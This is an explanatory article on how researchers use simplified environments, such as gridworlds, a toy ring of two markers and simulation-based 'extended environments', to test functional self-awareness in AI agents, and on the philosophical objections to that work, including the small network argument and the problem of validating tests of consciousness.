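# Simplified environments as testbeds for self-awareness in AI systems

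## What self-awareness means in these experiments

Self-awareness in artificial intelligence, as experimenters use the term, is a system's ability to acquire and use information about itself. A robot that picks out its own arm in a camera image has some self-awareness in this sense, as does a program that declines a question it would probably get wrong. This definition concerns what a system does and leaves open whether it feels anything. Much of the research uses simplified environments, which are artificial worlds with few objects, rules and actions, whose full state the experimenter knows and can change. Typical examples are boards of squares, two-player signalling games and simulated rooms with a mirror.

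### Agents, rewards and small worlds

Most of the systems in these experiments are agents, programs that receive observations and choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how an agent and its environment interact. The agent's internal state *z* is whatever it has kept from the past. Its policy π, the rule by which it acts, turns that state into an action, *a* = π(*z*). The environment then returns a new observation *o*. The agent computes its next internal state from the old state, the action and the observation, and the cycle repeats.

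Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The reward is a number that arrives after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. In very small problems, the agent can learn a table that has an entry for every situation and that a person can read. Larger problems need a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that training changes a little at a time. A person can't tell what the weights mean by looking at them, and two training runs with different random starting points, or seeds, may reach the same score in different ways. Convergence results for tables also may not hold for networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that teaches the classical algorithms on a small gridworld, lists assuming that they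 do as a common pitfall.

A gridworld is a board of squares on which the agent moves step by step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a well-known set of them. The boards are at most ten squares by ten, and the agent can move left, right, up or down. It loses one point for each step and gains fifty for reaching the goal square, so an agent that reaches the goal on its tenth step scores 40 points. An episode (one play of the game from its starting position) lasts at most a hundred steps. Leike and colleagues chose such simple worlds because they make the learning problem easy and leave few confounding factors.

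Whether an agent's observation shows the full state matters a good deal for self-awareness. When it does, Murphy's survey calls the problem a Markov decision process, and the agent can act well on the present observation alone. When part of the state is hidden, the problem is partially observable, and the agent has to carry information forward in its internal state. A gridworld in which the agent must discover which piece is its own is partially observable, because no single picture of the board contains that fact about the agent.

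### Four capacities under one name

Researchers use "self-awareness" for at least four capacities: distinguishing oneself from others, modelling one's own body or internal states, monitoring one's own confidence and errors, and knowing facts about what one is. A system can have one of these and lack the rest.

The mirror test is the classic test of whether an animal can tell itself from others. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) traces it to Gordon Gallup's work with chimpanzees, which recognised their own bodies in their reflections. Machines usually make this distinction by matching what they do or sense internally with what they see. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid robot its own joint angles and a camera view of two bodies, without labelling which was its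 own. The system learned from the fact that the robot's current posture fits one of the bodies in the current frame and is unlikely to fit any body in a frame from another time. After training, it identified the robot's own body in 99.69% of real scenes with a human and 99.50% of simulated scenes with a second, identical robot. GPT-5.5, a general model that handles text and images, was given the same scenes and joint angles and scored 61.67% in the two-robot case, where chance is 50%. Chen and colleagues note that infants of three to five months already detect the correspondence between the felt and seen movements of their limbs.

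The distinction between self and other can also apply to text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) examines whether language models can recognise their own writing, and treats this as a behavioural test of self-awareness. It describes earlier evidence as mixed, with only minimal improvements over baseline. Recognising one's own text and recognising one's own arm both involve distinguishing self from other, but they draw on different information, so results for one do not predict results for the other.

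Modelling oneself requires more than distinguishing oneself from others. A self-model is a part or internal state of a system that represents the system itself, and it should support predictions. Chen and colleagues trained a second network to compute, from the robot's joint angles, which points in space its body will fill. The robot used this model to find arm positions that would bring its hand to a small lamp, and it succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. When the training images always correctly marked the robot's own body, the overlap between predicted and true body was 0.902 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers swapped labels so that only half were right, the overlap fell to 0.107. In this robot, the two capacities are distinct, but learning the body model depends on the self-other distinction. A self-model may also represent something internal, such as where the system's attention lies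 or which internal state it will enter next.

Self-monitoring means tracking one's own processing or output, such as confidence or errors, in a way that can change later behaviour. The animal precedent is an experiment by Robert Hampton in which rhesus monkeys declined a memory test when their memory was weak. Experimenters need to separate being right from being able to tell when one is right. If an agent answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence is no higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. Type-2 AUROC measures this difference as the chance that the system is more confident on a correct answer than on a wrong one, with ties counting half. This agent scores 0.5, the value for uninformative confidence.

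Self-awareness in the sense of knowing facts about what one is comes up mainly with language models. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for these models, includes a "Minimal Self" task of 1,456 two-choice questions, drawn from datasets by Laine and colleagues (2024), that test whether a model can represent the limits of its own kind. An instruction tells the model that "you" refers to itself, the AI. *AwarenessBench* claims that this turns questions of general knowledge into direct tests of self-awareness. That claim seems too strong, because a model trained on a lot of text about AI systems could give the same answers about any of them, and the instruction already tells it which category to think of. A high score shows that the model knows about AI systems and can apply that knowledge when told to.

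Agents may also fail to act on such knowledge. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) places models that handle text and images in a simulated setting with a mirror. Some agents stated their own colour correctly and then took the wrong action. Someone who only interviewed these agents would have credited them with self-awareness that they did not show in their actions. Agents also often inspected the mirror first but still failed to work out which reflected figure moved because of them.

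Labels vary between authors. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review, divides the subject into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) use "self-awareness" only for a system's ability to monitor and respond to its own physical states, for instance by detecting damage, and list metacognitive awareness separately. A claim that a system is self-aware is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which capacity the author tested. Having more of that capacity also does not always improve performance. Meertens, Lee and Deroy cite a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) that varied what a swarm of warehouse robots could register about the position of boxes and about faults in their own bodies. The robots did not work most efficiently when they could register the most about both.

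### Felt experience is a further question

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to have a toothache or see red. Meertens and colleagues cite the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1995 distinguished it from access consciousness, in which a state's content is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. All four capacities above concern how information is made available and used. Meertens and colleagues nevertheless avoid the term "access consciousness" for machines, because it implies a subject to whom the information is available. Their notion of awareness doesn't require a unified subject, and they apply it to both swarms and single robots.

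Some philosophers use "self-awareness" to mean the felt side of experience. *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (2026) explains that phenomenologists such as Sartre and Zahavi use the term for a tacit sense of "mineness" that accompanies every conscious act and comes before any reflective thought of an "I". A creature could be self-aware in this sense and fail every test described so far. An experimenter can also confirm that a robot locates its own arm without learning whether there is anything it is like to be the robot.

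Linking these experiments to felt experience requires an argument, and the available ones rest on contested theories. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, 2025) draws on David Gamez's 2008 classification, which distinguishes four kinds of machine: those with the outward behaviour associated with consciousness, those with the associated cognitive characteristics, those with an architecture claimed to be a cause or correlate of human consciousness, and those with felt experience. Work on self-models and self-monitoring concerns the first three. Dror and colleagues point out that it bears on felt experience only if one assumes that building the right architecture could produce such experience.

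*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with one's degree of belief in competing theories of consciousness. For current language models, its output ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which level of description one takes to matter. Chandaria and colleagues warn that these figures show sensitivity to assumptions and are not an established range for the probability of consciousness. In such a calculation, finding that an agent has a self-model would be one piece of evidence, and its weight would depend on the theory. For example, self-representation is central to higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state, but it has little or no role in other theories.

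### Two markers on a ring

The simplest of the four capacities can require very little machinery, as an invented example shows. Two identical markers stand on a ring of squares. At every step, the agent moves its own marker one square left or right, and the other marker moves one square in a random direction. The agent receives the two positions as a list. The order of the list stays fixed during an episode but changes at random between episodes, so the agent cannot learn that the first marker is always its own.

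Whichever direction the agent picks, the other marker agrees with it half the time. The chance that it agrees *k* times in a row is 2^-*k*, which for *k* = 5 is 1/32, or about 3%. One disagreement rules a marker out for good, and on average it comes at the second step. A few lines of code are enough:

```
matches = [0, 0]
for step in range(5):
    move = random.choice([-1, +1])
    shifts = ring.step(move)      # how each marker moved
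    for i in (0, 1):
        matches[i] += (shifts[i] == move)
me = matches.index(max(matches))
```

The program errs only when the other marker has matched all five moves and the program then breaks the tie wrongly, which happens once in 64 episodes. Counting matches still works with some noise. If the agent's own marker moves the wrong way one step in ten, a single mismatch no longer rules a marker out, but each extra match one marker has over the other multiplies the odds that it is the agent's by nine. A lead of two matches therefore gives odds of 81 to 1.

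By the end, the variable `me` holds the right answer, and the program has distinguished itself from another agent. It has learned nothing about its body, because the programmer supplied the rule that its own marker moves as it chooses. The lead in matches could measure confidence, but the program never uses it. If one more line of code kept the program moving until the lead reached three, it would monitor itself in a minimal way. A standing objection to criteria of this type is that such small programs can meet so many of them.

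Two changes to the ring help show what the program can do. In the first, the other marker copies the agent's choice at every step. The counts then stay equal, and no observer with the same information could tell which marker is the agent's. *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), which describes a robot that raises its estimate of "self" when the movement it sees fits its own commands, accepts this consequence and adds that people also perceive agency over an arm that always moves in step with their commands. In the second change, the other marker no longer copies the agent, and the agent's own marker moves one step late. An observer could still identify it by comparing each movement with the previous choice. The program compares each movement with the current choice, so both markers match about half the time and its answer is no better than a guess.

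Meertens and colleagues, drawing on work by Harding and Sharadin, count something as an ability only if success is reliable and non-coincidental across a range of conditions. By that standard, the program can find itself on a ring without delays, but nothing broader should be claimed. A neural network that reaches the same score after reinforcement learning, say with a reward for steering its own marker to a goal square, is harder to judge. (Such learning can fail. In the video games of *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), people found themselves almost optimally, but well-known learning algorithms did not.) The network might count matches as the program does, have formed a representation of itself that it could use on other tasks, or exploit an accident of the design, such as a habit of starting the agent's marker on the same square. Because the score is the same in each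 case, it remains unclear what passing such a test shows, and whether it shows this only about the small agent on the ring or also about larger systems that nobody can test so completely.

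## Why researchers simplify, and the standing objections

Researchers use simplified environments mainly because the ground truth is known. On the ring of two markers, the experimenter knows at every step which marker belongs to the agent, and can check whether the agent has identified it correctly. Studies of self-awareness rarely allow such a check. If a language model reports that it is unsure of an answer, researchers can mark the answer right or wrong, but they have no independent record of the internal state the report is supposed to describe.

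Researchers also simplify to gain control over the agent. They can read every number inside it, choose its whole training history and record everything it encounters. They can copy a trained agent a hundred times, restore it to an earlier state, or switch off one part and leave the rest intact, as lesion studies of self-models do. Damage to an animal's brain is never this precise, and researchers cannot put the same animal through the same moment twice.

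Repetition matters because training depends partly on chance. Suppose three training runs with different seeds all produce a self-model. Even if only 37% of runs did so in general, this would happen about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Twenty out of twenty would be equally unlikely at a true rate of 86%, so twenty runs give much stronger evidence about what training usually produces. Researchers can afford to train a gridworld agent twenty times, but usually not a large language model.

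Another drawback of studying language models is that they learn from text in which people write "I", describe their doubts and recognise themselves in mirrors. A model that writes "I am not sure" may be tracking its own uncertainty or continuing a familiar pattern of human speech. An agent that has only seen coloured squares cannot have copied a self-report from anyone, so some researchers look for self-models in agents trained without human language.

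### Frictionless brains and whole iguanas

The best-known general argument for simplifying comes from the cognitive scientist Randall Beer. In *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, he compares his models to the frictionless planes of physics, which do not exist but help physicists understand motion. Beer wants "frictionless brains", by which he means idealised nervous systems, bodies and environments that together produce coordinated behaviour. He evolves small networks by keeping and varying the better performers, then analyses network, body and environment as one system, using the mathematics of how states change over time.

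Simplified models still have to address something that interests people who study the mind. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, Beer studies "minimally cognitive behavior", the simplest behaviour that raises issues of genuine cognitive interest. His agent moves from side to side under falling objects and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer thought that early debates about dynamical models of the mind rested more on competing intuitions than on facts, and that models small enough to analyse in detail would give both sides something concrete to argue over. He admits that "cognitive interest" is somewhat subjective, and his method does not determine when a model is too simple.

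Researchers in artificial intelligence usually simplified by modelling one human ability, such as playing chess, in isolation. Dennett (1978), in *Why Not the Whole Iguana?*, suggested instead modelling a whole creature much simpler than a person, even an invented one. The choice matters for self-awareness because a chess program has no body to locate and little need to take account of itself, while even a simple whole creature has to tell its own movements from other events.

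Philosophers of science have one justification for studying a complicated system through a model that leaves most of it out. It applies when many systems behave alike although their parts differ. Physicists say that such systems belong to one universality class, and a very sparse model can explain the shared behaviour if it belongs to the class too. Whether self-aware systems form such a class is an open question. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, describe a use for sparse models that doesn't depend on one. They discuss active materials, which move or organise themselves without anything like a brain. Some of these behave in ways that researchers had expected to require internal representation. Whether or not the materials count as cognitive, they show that this expectation was wrong. Brancazio and Meyer hold that Beer's method can correct such mistakes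 too, and that his models can also explain behaviour in their own right.

### Five kinds of claim

Results from simplified environments can support five kinds of claims, and most disputes about these results start when someone interprets a claim as stronger than the experiment supports.

The most modest claim a simplified environment can support is that something is possible, and one working case is enough to establish it. The ring program proves that a system with two counters can distinguish itself from another agent, even if no animal or other machine does it that way.

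An experiment can also show that a mechanism suffices for some performance under stated conditions. Counting matches suffices on the ring as long as the other marker doesn't copy the agent and the agent's own marker moves without delay. The experimenter has to rule out that something else in the system produces the performance, which is easy for a few lines of code and hard for a trained network. Even then, a sufficient mechanism need not be the one that another system uses. *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, a contribution to a debate on robot and animal models, warns that a modeller who checks only behaviour may end up describing a realisation different from the one in living organisms.

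Ablation supports the claim that a self-model is necessary only for the agent tested, and the claim should say so. Deleting the counters from the ring program lowers its success rate to one half, so that program needs them. Without noise, a different program could cross out a marker at its first disagreement and never count anything.

The fourth use is to refute universal claims. A claim about all systems covers small ones too, so one counterexample in a simplified environment is enough to refute it. The ring program, for example, refutes the claim that no system can tell itself from others without a model of its body. Anyone who holds that claim has to give it up or narrow it to, say, systems that see through a camera.

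Finally, a simplified environment can show whether a measuring method works when the answer is known. Suppose a researcher builds a self-model into half of a set of agents and gives all of them to a colleague who doesn't know which are which. If the colleague's probe reports a self-model in every agent, the probe is unreliable, and it is better to learn this on a gridworld than on a system whose contents nobody knows. A method that passes may still fail on a larger network that stores the information in another form, so researchers should test whether it transfers to the larger system, as they should with findings.

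### Microworlds

Objections to small artificial worlds are older than most of these experiments. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered questions and carried out commands, given in English, about a simulated table of blocks. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hoped that work on such "microworlds" would lead step by step to general understanding. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a microworld is not a small piece of the everyday world. Buying a present or keeping a promise makes sense only against a background of human purposes and practices, which SHRDLU lacked. Dreyfus argued that this background could not be assembled from self-contained pieces, because each piece already presupposes it.

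Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, whose hand-written rules did not extend to ordinary life. Machines can now handle a great deal of ordinary language, but they learned to do so by training on enormous amounts of text, not by joining up microworlds. His objection therefore counts against any hope that enlarging ring programs will produce a system that understands its own place in the world. It does not count against a possibility proof or a counterexample, since neither needs to be developed into a larger system.

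Defenders of agents like Beer's can also reply that Winograd's program worked with a tidy symbolic description of its blocks, while Beer's agents receive sensor values and act, and their actions change what they sense next. A search process, rather than a programmer, finds the solution. This answers only part of the objection, because the designer has still decided in advance what the agent is, what counts as another agent and which facts can matter. On the ring, "self" means one of two markers. For a language model that runs as thousands of copies at once, it is unclear whether the self would be the weights, one copy or one conversation, and an experiment that fixes the answer beforehand cannot help settle it.

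### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. This criticism applies especially strongly to work on self-awareness. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed, without showing it, that the program understands. McDermott proposed giving the part a meaningless label, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone still believes it does what the old name suggested.

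The last line of the ring program stores its answer in a variable called `me`, but the program would work exactly the same if the variable were called `x7`. To justify the name `me`, the variable should let an observer read which marker is the agent's. It should also affect the agent's behavior, so that if the experimenter overwrote it with the other marker's number, the agent would start to treat that marker as its own. The program stops as soon as it sets the variable, so `me` meets only the first condition and hardly qualifies as a self-model.

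McDermott's complaint puts the burden of proof on whoever names a part "self-model" or "attention schema", but it doesn't show that the name is undeserved. Simplified environments make that proof easier to obtain, since an experimenter can overwrite one variable and watch what changes. They also make it more tempting to read too much into the name, because the agent has so few parts that a suggestive label can pass for an explanation of the whole.

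### Real animals and invented ones

An animat is a simulated or robotic animal, such as Beer's circle-catching agent, that need not correspond to any real species. Webb's *Animals Versus Animats* (2009) turned Dennett's title against such work with its subtitle, "Or Why Not Model the Real Iguana?" She argued that if animat results are to matter for biology, somebody must at some point make a claim about the mechanisms of real animals, and that the way to make and check such a claim is to study a particular animal closely. She had earlier made a similar argument about robots, saying that a modeller cannot assume generality, though it may emerge from studying specific instances, and that behaviour needs to be studied in terms of the problems real animals face in real environments.

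Several replies granted part of this. Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, agree that researchers in the field are building models, and that talk of "synthesis" has sometimes hidden this. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, calls Webb's case for specific targets strong, but argues that models can be biologically relevant in many ways, even when they deliberately depart from any one animal. Husbands (2009), in *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?*, offers a precedent from around 1950. William Grey Walter's work on robot "tortoises" and conditioned reflexes drew on a close study of Pavlov, yet his model was exploratory and did not target a specific animal. Walter himself thought it was so simple that any detailed comparison with living creatures would be only conjecture.

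Walter's caution suggests a way to settle most of the dispute. A model without a target can generate ideas and refute universal claims, but it cannot by itself support a claim about how a particular animal works. Artificial intelligence is a slightly different case, because a gridworld agent is itself an AI system, so a finding about it is already a finding about a real machine. To meet Webb's demand, researchers then need to say which system their claim is about. The gridworld experiment is enough if the claim is about the gridworld agent, but if it is about a deployed language model, the finding is a hypothesis to test on that model, preferably after testing it on a second small agent with a different design.

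### The small network argument

The objection that people raise most often to the ring program is that it is too small to be self-aware in any sense worth the name. Its worked-out version concerns felt experience. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, looked at theories that identify consciousness with some process in the brain. For each of them, they argued, one can describe a tiny network that has the process and that nobody would want to call conscious. These are their main examples:

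| Proposed basis of consciousness | A tiny network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which signals feed back | Two neurons, each connected to the other |
| Synchronous or oscillating activity | Three interconnected neurons firing together |
| Competition that settles into a stable resonance | Seven neurons: three that compete, three for input and one control neuron |
| A closed loop of perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as a sensor neuron and an output neuron |
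| Complexity of connections | Nine neurons in three clusters |

Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman had proposed to measure complexity by looking for a cluster with only loose links to the rest of the network and a rich repertoire of internal states. For their last case, Herzog and colleagues make the links between three clusters as weak as necessary and give each neuron *p* bits, and so 2^*p* possible states. The three neurons of a cluster agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in the next 50, and so on, with half the time for each further bit. The total is 200 × (1 − 2^-*p*) milliseconds, so the nine neurons can have as many states as one likes and still finish voting within 200 milliseconds. This example is weaker than the two-neuron loop, because the network is small only in its number of neurons, and the complexity has moved inside them. With ten bits,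 each neuron has 1,024 states and has to finish its last vote in about 0.2 milliseconds.

Adding a further requirement doesn't obviously help. A small network can have attention if a second small group of neurons sends it one extra input. A basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people, so a simple system can have that sort of cognition too. On size, Herzog and colleagues imagine a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no obvious reason to think it more capable of consciousness than a line of three. They conclude that such features are often trivially necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They do not think consciousness is beyond science, and offer the argument as a benchmark for future theories.

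Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, made the benchmark one of four criteria and applied them to thirteen theories. They argue that a theorist can respond to the small network argument in two ways. The first is to deny that the tiny network is conscious and add a condition that excludes it, but the added condition may then explain more about consciousness than the original mechanism did. The second is to accept that tiny networks are conscious. The theorist must then say which ones, with no data to guide the choice, because experiments that contrast conscious with unconscious processing exist for people but not for three-neuron circuits. The human brain would also contain billions of conscious subsystems, and the theory would have to explain why a person seems to have a single experience.

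Theories that give a role to self-representation differ in how well they avoid counting trivial programs as conscious. Higher-order theories, which make self-representation central, imply that a trivial program is conscious if any two-stage computation counts as higher-order. If only something like human thinking counts, they avoid that result but can no longer be used to determine which animals or machines are conscious. Attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and attributes consciousness to itself based on that model. Doerig and colleagues think this theory plausibly avoids the problem, because the system must describe what attention is and not merely where it points. But they add that the problem may return if researchers define attention modelling computationally, for instance as a map of where extra processing takes place. An agent in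 a simplified environment can easily have such a map.

Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, ask why attention schema theory should be treated so leniently on this point, given that fairly simple artificial networks could achieve its functions at least to some degree. They defend their own higher-order theory by listing what it requires. A mechanism must distinguish internally generated activity from activity triggered by the senses, and meaningful signals from noise. It must also send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. A few nodes in a hierarchy can't do all this. The reply works, but it relies heavily on the general reasoning system, so it faces the question Doerig and colleagues ask about every added condition.

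Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the system broadcasts it widely. Naccache (2020), who has contributed to the theory since 2001, maintains that it can solve the small network problem. Workspace theorists also build small networks themselves. In *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) modelled how people overlook conspicuous but irrelevant stimuli, and claimed only that a minimal network may help clarify the brain phenomena involved. A model of a conscious process need not be conscious, but the theorist still has to explain what the model lacks.

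### What the argument refutes

The argument is that some small network has feature F, that network is not conscious, and therefore F is not sufficient for consciousness. The reasoning is valid, so the conclusion depends on the premises, and nobody has observed that the network is not conscious. Herzog and colleagues themselves put it in terms of what one "would not like" to call conscious. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) considers theories that attribute more consciousness to an extremely simple system than to a person. This mismatch can refute a theory only for someone who takes the system's simplicity as evidence against such consciousness, and Hoel asks researchers to state that inference openly. Most people will accept the inference for a thermostat, but it becomes less secure as the network grows, and the argument gives no size at which to stop applying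 it.

Let F be self-monitoring or the distinction between self and other. The first premise is then that the small network really has F. A critic can use the argument against claims of consciousness, but not to deny that the network has the functional capacity, because the example depends on the network having it. So the argument doesn't refute a functional criterion. It may show that the criterion is easy to meet, and an experimenter who wants a more demanding one can require success across more conditions or use of the same self-model on several tasks. Requiring more neurons would not help, as the example of ten billion neurons in a line shows.

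The thermostat example does not refute the use of simplified environments, because the size of a system is separate from the richness of its world. A thermostat is a small system in a real house, and a very large network could be put on a ten-by-ten board. The two are connected in practice, since a small world usually contains fewer difficulties that would defeat a small system, so passing a test there does less to distinguish one system from another. Researchers therefore have a reason to run comparison systems, such as one of equal size without the feature under test.

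The argument does count against inferring felt experience from F, but only if F is taken to be sufficient, and many people don't take it that way. Dror and colleagues describe an assessment by Butlin and colleagues (2025) in which each indicator of consciousness shifts one's confidence without settling the matter. A single counterexample proves little against this approach, just as fever remains evidence of influenza although other illnesses cause it. The size of the shift depends on how often F occurs with and without consciousness. If nine in ten conscious systems had F and only one in ten others did, finding F would multiply the odds of consciousness by nine. If eight in ten of the others had it too, the factor would be about 1.1. The small network examples suggest that some indicators may be closer to the second case, but confirming this would require already knowing which systems are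 conscious.

### Validating a test for consciousness

Every test has a sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and a specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly rules out. Experimenters can calculate both for functional self-awareness in a simplified environment because they built the cases. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) call validation the toughest challenge for tests of felt experience, because there is no independent way to establish which members of the target population are conscious. Both rates also vary between populations. Following commands, for example, is good evidence of consciousness in a patient with a brain injury but poor evidence in an AI system.

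Bayne and colleagues consider three strategies for justifying a new test of consciousness. One is to present it as a variant of an accepted test. Doctors take it as a sign of consciousness when a patient obeys a spoken command, so it seems reasonable to do the same when the brain activity of a patient who can't move shows that they are imagining a game of tennis on request. This strategy doesn't justify using the new test outside the population in which the original test works.

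Another strategy is to derive the test from a theory. However, researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and most of them concern healthy adult humans, so it is often unclear what they imply for anything else. The strategy also risks circularity, because researchers need tests to confirm the theory that is supposed to justify the tests. Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2025) describe a related mistake, the "analytical fallacy", in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*. For example, someone might adopt a theory that consciousness is integrated information, measure integrated information in a machine and report that the machine is conscious, although that conclusion came from the theory and not from the measurement. A researcher who finds a self-model in a gridworld agent and cites a theory that self-models produce consciousness would be making the same mistake.

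Bayne and colleagues favour a strategy that resembles the history of the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, then built instruments that roughly agreed with those judgements, and eventually trusted the instruments enough to correct the judgements. Researchers would first test for consciousness in adults who can report their experience, where several tests should agree with one another. They would then apply the tests that did well to neighbouring groups, such as infants or unresponsive patients, revise their confidence in each test according to how the results fit together, and repeat the process with more distant groups. The method assumes that consciousness is a natural kind, with a common underlying nature to discover, as heat turned out to have. AI systems would be among the last cases tested, along with lab-grown neural tissue. A grid-world agent without language would be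 a poor starting point because it cannot give the reports that the method relies on at first.

Hoel raises a difficulty that would remain even with better tests. A theory of consciousness predicts a system's experience from its inner workings, while scientists infer the experience from reports and other behaviour. If the system were replaced with one that behaves identically but works differently inside, scientists would infer the same experience. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches that inference, which counts against the theory. If the prediction can never change, because it depends on behaviour alone, the theory is trivial because nothing could count against it. Hoel thinks that theories requiring continual learning escape this dilemma, and concludes that present language models, which do not continually learn, are not conscious. That conclusion also assumes that whatever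 is conscious must fall under some testable theory. Without this assumption, one could accept the dilemma and infer only that nobody can tell whether language models are conscious.

In a simplified environment, the replacement can actually be built. Five steps on the noiseless ring allow 2,016 different histories of choices and movements. A table that lists the counting program's answer for each history behaves exactly as the program does, but without counting anything. An experimenter who inspects both can see that only the program keeps a running record of which marker follows its choices. Researchers do not yet have a case with a known answer that would let them decide whether this difference has any bearing on felt experience.

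## Environments built so that success depends on self-reflection

An ordinary environment responds to what an agent has done. If stepping on a button makes spikes appear, an agent that steps on enough buttons will learn the pattern. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes an obstacle course with no button, where spikes appear if the agent would have stepped on one had it been there. To determine this, the environment must be able to run a copy of the agent. The authors call this an extended environment, and they propose using a large collection of them to measure self-reflection, by which they mean acting on considerations about one's own hypothetical behaviour.

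### An environment that simulates the agent

Let *h* be the history so far, made up of the agent's actions and its percepts (each a reward and an observation). An agent π maps a history to an action, π(*h*), and an ordinary environment μ maps a history to the next percept, μ(*h*). An extended environment also takes the agent as an input, so the next percept is μ(π, *h*). This lets the environment evaluate π on any history, including one that never happened. The definition of an agent stays the same, so standard learning programs can run in these environments.

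Rewinding an ordinary environment would not achieve the same thing. If an experimenter sent the agent down one path, then reset the world and sent it down another, the agent would still remember the first path. Using a separate copy does not affect the agent's memory.

In an example called Tempting Button, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. In the other rooms, the agent's own action has no effect, and the environment runs a copy of the agent on the true history with the latest observation replaced by "there is a button".

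| Room | Agent's action | Simulated action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Push | Not used | +1 |
| Button | Don't push | Not used | −1 |
| No button | Anything | Push | −1 |
| No button | Anything | Don't push | +1 |

Suppose an agent that always pushes visits four rooms, and only the first has a button. It pushes and gains a point. In each of the other three rooms, the environment shows a button to a copy of the agent, the copy pushes, and the agent loses a point. The total is −2, or −0.5 per turn. An agent that never pushes loses a point in the first room and gains one in each of the others, which gives +0.5 per turn. Pushing a real button has no bad consequences, then or later, yet an agent disposed to push does worse. In Newcomb's problem, which has a similar structure, a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller sum alone.

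Alexander and colleagues ran four standard agents on this task for 100,000 steps, with five seeds each. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the best, averaged −0.449 per turn, and DQN, its neural-network version, averaged −0.467. A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, averaged −0.498 and −0.242. If the copy pushes as often as the agent does, an agent that pushes with probability *p* averages 0.5 − *p*. Pushing at random half the time would then average zero, which is better than all four agents. Their scores correspond to pushing about 95%, 97%, nearly 100% and 74% of the time.

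### From one environment to a measure

The proposed measure adapts one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which defines an agent's intelligence by its performance across all suitable ordinary environments. Alexander and colleagues use the same formula for extended ones:

Υ_ext(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π collects in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20. The sum covers every well-behaved environment, which is one that a computer can run and in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1. Tempting Button doesn't qualify because its rewards add up without limit, but shrinking later rewards would fix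 this.

The argument that a high score requires self-reflection rests on an analogy. If a game's rules depend on what is in a box, and players may open the box at no cost, those who look inside have an advantage. In an extended environment, the agent's own policy takes the place of the box. Many rewards will be unpredictable to an agent that considers only what has actually happened, but an agent that can work out what it would do in other situations can make sense of them.

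This argument is informal, but Alexander and colleagues do prove that two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still receive different scores. One of their agents always takes action *a*. The other would take *b* only after a particular history in which it had already taken *b*, so in practice it always takes *a* too. An environment that simulates this impossible history can reward the first agent and not the second. The proof shows that the measure detects differences that ordinary tests miss, and that these differences need not involve self-reflection, since neither agent examines itself.

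### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also use impossible histories to improve standard agents. Their "reality check" transformation makes an agent check whether it would have taken every action in its history. If so, it acts as it normally would. Otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. The check never fails on a genuine history, so the transformed agent behaves exactly like the original in every ordinary environment.

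The transformation can make a large difference in an extended environment. In an environment called Ignore Rewards, the agent gains a point if it acts as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero, and loses a point otherwise. A Q-learner's choices depend on its rewards, so it will almost certainly at some point take an action that it would not have taken after seeing only zeros. From then on, the copy of the transformed agent that sees only zero rewards repeats its first action. The environment therefore rewards that action and punishes all others, which a Q-learner can easily learn.

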